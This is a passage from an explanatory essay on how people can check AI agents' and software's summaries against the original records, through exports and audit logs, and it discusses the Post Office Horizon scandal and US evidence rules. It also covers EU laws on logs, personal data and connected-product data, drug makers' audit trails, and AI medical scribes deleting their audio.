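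An unused route can also break without anyone noticing. If the owner opens the viewer once a month to read her random sample, she will discover a failure before she urgently needs the viewer.

### Keeping the records in ordinary files

Some programmers in the Claude Code discussion wanted to do without a special display. One suggested that the program write its full output to a file and let people read it with *less*, a text viewer that is about 40 years old. A retired engineer recalled that on busy websites he had needed only access to the log files and standard tools to search them. If the output is in a file, the company that makes the agent has to maintain only that file, because other people already maintain programs that can open it.

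Local-first software applies a similar idea to people's own work. The research group Ink & Switch introduced the term in 2019 for programs that keep the main copy of a person's data on that person's devices and use servers mainly to share and back it up. If the company behind a program closes or drops a feature, the person still has the data. Open file formats, whose rules anyone can read and use, make it more likely that another program can open that data.

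Ouilhet Olmos could trace Alicia's claim about courage because he built the agent and could open the notes and the essay as files. He acknowledges that an ordinary user of such an agent could not have traced it, because Alicia has no screen for doing so.

The crockery shop can't easily become fully local-first. The owner, her assistant and the agent all change the same table, so the software would have to merge their edits if two of them changed the same row while offline. The payment company and the courier also keep their own records. But the shop software could export the complaints every night as a CSV file, which is plain text with one row per line and commas between the columns. Any spreadsheet program can open a CSV file, and programs written 20 years from now probably will too.

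CSV files can't hold photographs, so the export has to save the pictures of cracked teapots separately, under their order numbers. The files also usually show each row only as it stood on the night of the export. If the export writes an order date of 1 September as 01/09, a spreadsheet with American settings will read it as 9 January, and the owner will find mistakes that the agent never made. She can avoid this by having the export write the year first, then the month and the day.

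Like the execution log, the exports are independent of the agent only if the agent can't change them. The shop software should save them somewhere the agent can read but not write, and it could send their hashes to the owner's accountant along with the log's hashes.

An export file costs much less than a full set of screens. The shop's 6,240 complaints a year would fit in a few megabytes of text, and the software maker has only one export to maintain. But the file can contain only what the shop receives. If the courier sends only a delivery date and keeps the driver's scans and photographs on its own servers, the owner can't export them, even though they may be needed to settle a dispute about whether the teapot arrived on the 9th.

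## Legal rights to the records behind a summary

The shop owner can't export the driver's scans from the courier's servers, but her customer may have a legal right to see them. Courts and regulators dealt with summaries whose originals were hidden long before AI agents existed. Their rules differ on who may see the originals, and few were written for shop owners.

### Summaries as evidence in American courts

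Suppose the owner trades in the United States and sues her slower courier over a year of breakages. She has 600 complaints with photographs, too many for a jury to read, so her agent condenses them into a one-page table of breakages and costs. Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Summaries to Prove Content*, lets a court accept a table like this as proof of what voluminous records contain. In return, she must let the courier examine or copy the originals, or duplicates of them, at a reasonable time and place. The judge can also order her to bring them to court.

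The committee that drafted the original rule in the 1970s explained in its note, reprinted with the Federal Rules of Evidence, that a summary is the only practicable way to present the contents of so many records. The committee relied on the other side to catch errors, since it has every reason to look for them and can pay someone to do it. The courier's lawyers would want to find that 40 of the 600 parcels had travelled with the other courier. On an ordinary Monday, nobody has as much reason to check the agent's report, except perhaps a customer who wants his £42.

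The courier also gets all 600 complaints and can choose which to open. A related rule, Rule 106, printed in Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), deals with selective quotation. Someone who introduces part of a statement can be made to introduce any other part that in fairness belongs with it.

Rule 1006 changed on 1 December 2024 because courts had disagreed about it. Some told juries that a summary was not evidence, or refused to accept one until the underlying records were in evidence. Others refused a summary because those records were already in evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules, wanted to make clear that the summary is itself evidence. The new text allows it whether or not anyone has introduced the originals. Charts that only help a lawyer explain a point now come under Rule 107, and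 the jury can't normally take them into its deliberations unless all parties agree (American Association for Justice, *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*, 2024).

The amendment let juries rely more heavily on summaries but kept the duty to make the originals available. The argument for access supports a similar arrangement, in which people use the summary but can still check it.

Rule 1006 works less well when the machine has made a judgement. The courier can check a table of delivery dates against the records, but if the agent has examined 600 photographs and concluded that 450 cracks happened in the post, the courier can't tell from the photographs whether its method is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) set out a proposed Rule 707 for machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. If no expert witness presented the output, it would have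 to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), dated 17 May, the committee recommended no action for now and planned to study a revised version.

### What Post Office branch managers could not see

One of the most harmful examples of people losing access to the records behind a figure involved ordinary accounting software in Britain. The Post Office is a state-owned company, and independent subpostmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 it installed Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu that recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.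 In all, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data.

Subpostmasters could count their cash and view or print lists of recent transactions at the branch. But Horizon produced those lists, so they were only as accurate as its entries, and older lists soon became unavailable. Fujitsu held the long-term audit data, the files on known faults and the records of what its engineers had done. A subpostmaster who wanted any of this had to persuade the Post Office to ask Fujitsu for it.

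Sometimes the branch's own lists were enough to reveal an error. In 2015 a branch worker at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. A fault made Horizon record it four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Four entries for one delivery are easy to recognise as a mistake. Other faults arose deeper in the system and left no sign that branch staff could recognise. In the later litigation, experts for both sides agreed that subpostmasters could identify some causes of shortfalls from their reports but would find others difficult or impossible to identify.

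Mrs Stubbs, a subpostmaster, reported unexplained shortfalls and never saw the outcome of any investigation. The Post Office had promised her MP a full investigation, but the MP received no results either. In a 2019 judgment quoted in evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the judge found that the "investigation" seemed to consist of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". He held that this was not an investigation in any normal sense. The shop owner would make the same mistake if she asked her agent whether it had counted the days correctly and accepted its answer.

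That judgment came from a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates. A second trial examined the software itself and led to the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), known as the Horizon Issues judgment, on 16 December 2019. The judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause, and had caused, shortfalls in branch accounts. He considered the original version "not remotely robust" and the version introduced in 2010 only somewhat better. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert or change branch transactions from a distance without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), the subpostmasters' barristers, conclude in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party needs a realistic case supported by careful evidence from experts and witnesses.

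Horizon therefore fails the definition of unmediated access in two ways. Subpostmasters could reach the records only through the system whose accuracy was in dispute, and other people could alter those records. Better evidence existed throughout. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew.

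### The presumption that computers work

English law made it harder for subpostmasters to question Horizon. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors to prove that a computer was working properly before a court could use a document it produced. This grew burdensome as computer evidence became common, and in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the requirement, as Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* recounts. The Post Office supported the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, in the words of the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

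A defendant can rebut this presumption only with evidence of a fault, and that evidence is usually inside a system that someone else controls. A barrister quoted by Computer Weekly said subpostmasters had to account to juries for Horizon's problems when all they could do was point to the shortfalls. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly reported his shortfalls to the Post Office's helpline. The Post Office sued him in the civil courts, where he represented himself and lost in 2007. He had to pay about £26,000 for the shortfall and £321,000 in costs.

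How much the presumption contributed is open to dispute. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its writer knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. The presumption could still have had an effect, because prosecutors did not have to start by proving that Horizon worked. But the 2021 appeals were decided on questions of investigation and disclosure, so abolishing the presumption without giving defendants access to the records would probably have left many of them in much the same position.

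Reform has been slow. The government's call for evidence ran from January to April 2025. On 10 March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Courts could have accepted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could, or if they were satisfied that it was reliable. An earlier government, quoted in the debate, had objected that almost every criminal case uses some computer evidence and a change could obstruct prosecutors. The amendment would have answered this objection, because most such evidence goes unchallenged and prosecutors would not have had to prove that unchallenged evidence was reliable.

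The minister preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run, and Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for subpostmasters for years, gave the minister the benefit of the doubt but pointed out that her plan left the presumption in place. He also read from her letter about other countries. Courts in France, for example, require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

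The next changes to those rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not address her point. Most of them took effect on 5 October. They leave the parts on hearsay and expert evidence unchanged and add nothing on computer evidence. The rule committee did not discuss the subject when it approved them, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*. At the same meeting, it agreed that its rules cannot decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so new rules may make it easier to challenge a computer's output without removing the presumption.

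### European rules on logs and personal data

English evidence law helps people only once they are in court. Three European Union laws cover records before that stage, and they give different rights to different people.

The AI Act's rules on logs apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring, border control and certain regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Authorities can ask to see the logs, but none of these articles gives that right to the people the system makes decisions about. Article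 86 entitles some of them to have the deployer explain the AI's role in a decision.

A rejected job applicant could therefore receive an explanation of why the system ranked her low but have no right under the AI Act to check it against the log. A 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, including logging, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that handles complaints about teapots is not on the high-risk list, so the logging duties would not apply to it.

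The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals more. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds personal data about them and get a copy. The organisation must also disclose what it uses the data for, who has received the data and, if the data came from someone else, whatever it knows about the source. It normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the teapot customer could use this right against the shop. He could ask for his order, his message, the delivery date, and the agent's decision and the reason for it. He could also ask the courier for its scans and any photograph of the parcel on his doorstep.

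The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a person who asks for a copy of their data must receive a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all of it. This can mean extracts from documents, or whole documents, if the person needs them to understand the data and exercise their rights. The case involved an Austrian who had asked a credit information agency for a copy of his data and received a list in summary form. British courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it. If the shop sent the customer only one sentence written by its agent, a court that followed the ruling would expect the shop to provide the actual entries.

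Article 15 also gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In another Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The right to an explanation applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It is doubtful that a refused £42 refund qualifies, but the customer can ask for both dates either way.

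### Raw and derived data in the Data Act

The third law, the Data Act, has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers data from connected products, such as cars, farm machinery and smart appliances. The user of a connected product is entitled to the data it generates, free of charge and at the same quality as the company that holds the data. That company must also supply the metadata needed to interpret the data, such as the time and unit of each reading. If the owner ran her shop from Dublin and packed a small sensor in some parcels to record knocks, she would be entitled to the sensors' data on these terms. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed to give the user access to their data, directly where this is relevant and technically feasible.

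The Act covers raw data and data that a company has cleaned or converted to make them usable. It excludes information the company has inferred or derived through substantial further investment, for example with a complex proprietary algorithm. The owner could therefore get the force and time of each knock, but not necessarily the manufacturer's "damage risk score" for the parcel. The law requires only a workable distinction between a reading and a conclusion drawn from it, so data can still be covered if human choices shaped them.

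This line works well for checking a summary. If the manufacturer's app reports that a parcel had a low risk of damage, the owner can look at the recorded knocks and judge for herself. The exclusion would be more of a problem for her if she wanted to learn why the score was wrong.

Another part of the Data Act is closer to what most shops need. It gives customers of cloud services, including much of the software that businesses rent online, the right to switch providers and take their data with them. That data includes what the customer put in and what the service produced through the customer's use, but not the provider's trade secrets. A shop in Dublin could use this right to retrieve its complaints table, though the right is designed for customers who are leaving and does not guarantee those who stay a convenient screen for viewing their records.

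| Law | Who can get something | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers, deployers and, on request, authorities | Logs of high-risk systems, kept for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain high-risk decisions | An explanation |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person the data are about | A copy of their own data |
| Data Act, connected products | The product's user | Raw and cleaned data, with metadata |
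| Data Act, cloud services | The service's customer | An export of their data when they switch |

### Original records in medicines manufacturing

The rules for drug makers go further than a right of access by requiring someone to look at the records. Before a company sells a batch of tablets, a laboratory tests whether they contain the right amount of the active ingredient and puts the result on a certificate, for example 99.2% of the stated dose. That figure would look the same whether the laboratory tested the batch once or tested it five times and reported the only pass.

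Regulators therefore want the original records, which they expect to show who made each entry and when, and to be complete enough for someone else to reconstruct the work. A printout is often not enough. For example, many laboratories use an instrument that separates a sample into its ingredients and draws a peak for each one. The area under the peak gives the amount, and an analyst can change that area by moving the line where the peak begins. A printed chart shows only the final version. In the electronic original, a reviewer can enlarge the peak, see where the line runs and find earlier versions.

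Under the annex on computerised systems in the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, companies should consider, based on risk, keeping an audit trail of relevant changes and deletions. They must document the reasons for such changes and review the trails regularly. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2018 guidance on data integrity recommends that whoever reviews a production or laboratory record also review the audit trail of changes to it. For the shop, this would mean that whoever approves the weekly refusals also looks at what the agent changed in those rows.

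In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft annex on AI for this guide, along with stricter drafts on computerised systems and documentation. The AI annex would allow models in critical work only if they do not learn while in use and always give the same output for the same input. Large language models could do only non-critical work, and a qualified person would have to remain responsible for checking that their output was suitable. Under these drafts, a drug maker could not let an agent like the shop's decide whether a batch was safe to sell, however good its logs were.

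This is expensive, but it makes sense for medicines because a patient can't inspect a tablet and a bad batch can kill people. The shop could adopt the inexpensive parts, such as keeping the original photographs and requiring a reason whenever anyone edits a decision.

### When the original is gone

All these rights depend on the record still existing. AI medical scribes, for example, often need the recording of a consultation only for a short time. Depending on the product and the hospital's contract, a scribe may never store the audio, may delete it once it has produced a transcript or the doctor has signed the note, or may keep it for a set period. Abridge, an American company, lets doctors select a phrase in a draft and go to the part of the conversation it came from, but only while that material is still stored.

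There are good reasons to delete the audio. People tell doctors things they would tell nobody else, and a deleted recording can't be stolen. The GDPR also forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. But Fox and colleagues could find the errors in scribes' notes because they still had recordings or scripts of the consultations. If the audio has been deleted, a patient who reads a note a year later and remembers the conversation differently has nothing to compare it with. Article 15 would entitle her to a copy of the note, but the copy wouldn't show whether the note was accurate.

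A patient is better off if the clinic keeps the transcript, but another AI system wrote it and may have made mistakes. A transcript that turns "I don't have chest pain" into "I do have chest pain" will support a false note. One reasonable compromise is to keep the audio until the doctor has checked the note and the patient has had a few weeks to read and question it. This adds some privacy risk, and it won't help in a lawsuit three years later, when the audio is gone.

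Old computer systems can leave people in a similar position. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, which ran on floppy disks and also made errors. When Lord Beamish first raised the Capture cases, the Post Office told him it had no information about the system. He and other campaigners reconstructed the details from people who came forward. By March 2026 the woman in the first Capture case had died, and the case was on its way to the Court of Appeal.

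The shop could lose its records through routine deletion. The agent could summarise long complaints and delete the messages to keep the table tidy, or the software could discard photographs after 90 days. The AI Act's six-month minimum would not protect the owner even if it applied to her, because customers in England generally have six years to sue over a contract.

### Secrets, other people's data and delay

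Companies sometimes have legitimate reasons to withhold records. A manufacturer of parcel sensors that releases its records could reveal to a competitor how its product works. The Data Act lets the manufacturer insist on confidentiality measures before disclosure, and in exceptional cases refuse if it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage. In the case of the €10 phone contract, the Court of Justice ruled that disputes over trade secrets should go to a regulator or court, which can see the material and decide how much to disclose. That seems fairer than letting the company decide alone, though few people will pursue a small claim that far.

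Other people's privacy limits access too. The teapot customer can have his own row but not the other 119, so some errors are hard for him to find. If the agent refused every customer whose parcel was slow, no customer could detect the pattern from a single refusal. The owner can see all the rows, and a regulator could demand them.

A right to records can be worthless if they arrive too late. A month's wait is tolerable when the records concern a teapot, but someone whose benefits have stopped may not be able to wait that long. The subpostmasters waited much longer. The Horizon Issues judgment came nearly 13 years after Castleton lost his case.

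People also have to know about a right and take the trouble to use it. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about two thirds of people in the EU had heard of the right to see their data, and fewer than one in five had used it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts interpret "abuse", this could affect someone like the teapot customer, who wants the delivery date to win an argument about money.

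### Which rights reach someone who uses an agent

A person who uses an agent for personal use has a fairly good claim to their own records. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, they can ask the company that provides the agent for their conversations and other data linked to them, which may include a log of what the agent did on their behalf. They can also ask their bank and email provider for the records the agent worked on. Those records are better evidence because the agent didn't write most of them.

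The shop owner is in a weaker position than her customer. Most of the data in her complaints table is about other people, so Article 15 doesn't entitle her to it. Data protection law treats her as the person in charge of the data and gives her duties, including answering customers' requests. The law requires her contract with the software maker to let her choose whether personal data is returned or deleted when the service ends, but it doesn't require the maker to give her a sortable list, a nightly export or the agent's execution log before then.

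She has to get those from the contract. Before she signs up for a complaints agent, she can ask how long the maker keeps the log, whether she can download it without the agent's help, and whether the company will tell her before it removes a screen or a column. A small shop can't negotiate much with a large software company, but it can compare products on these points. If her customer asks for his data, she will need the delivery date and the execution log within a month.
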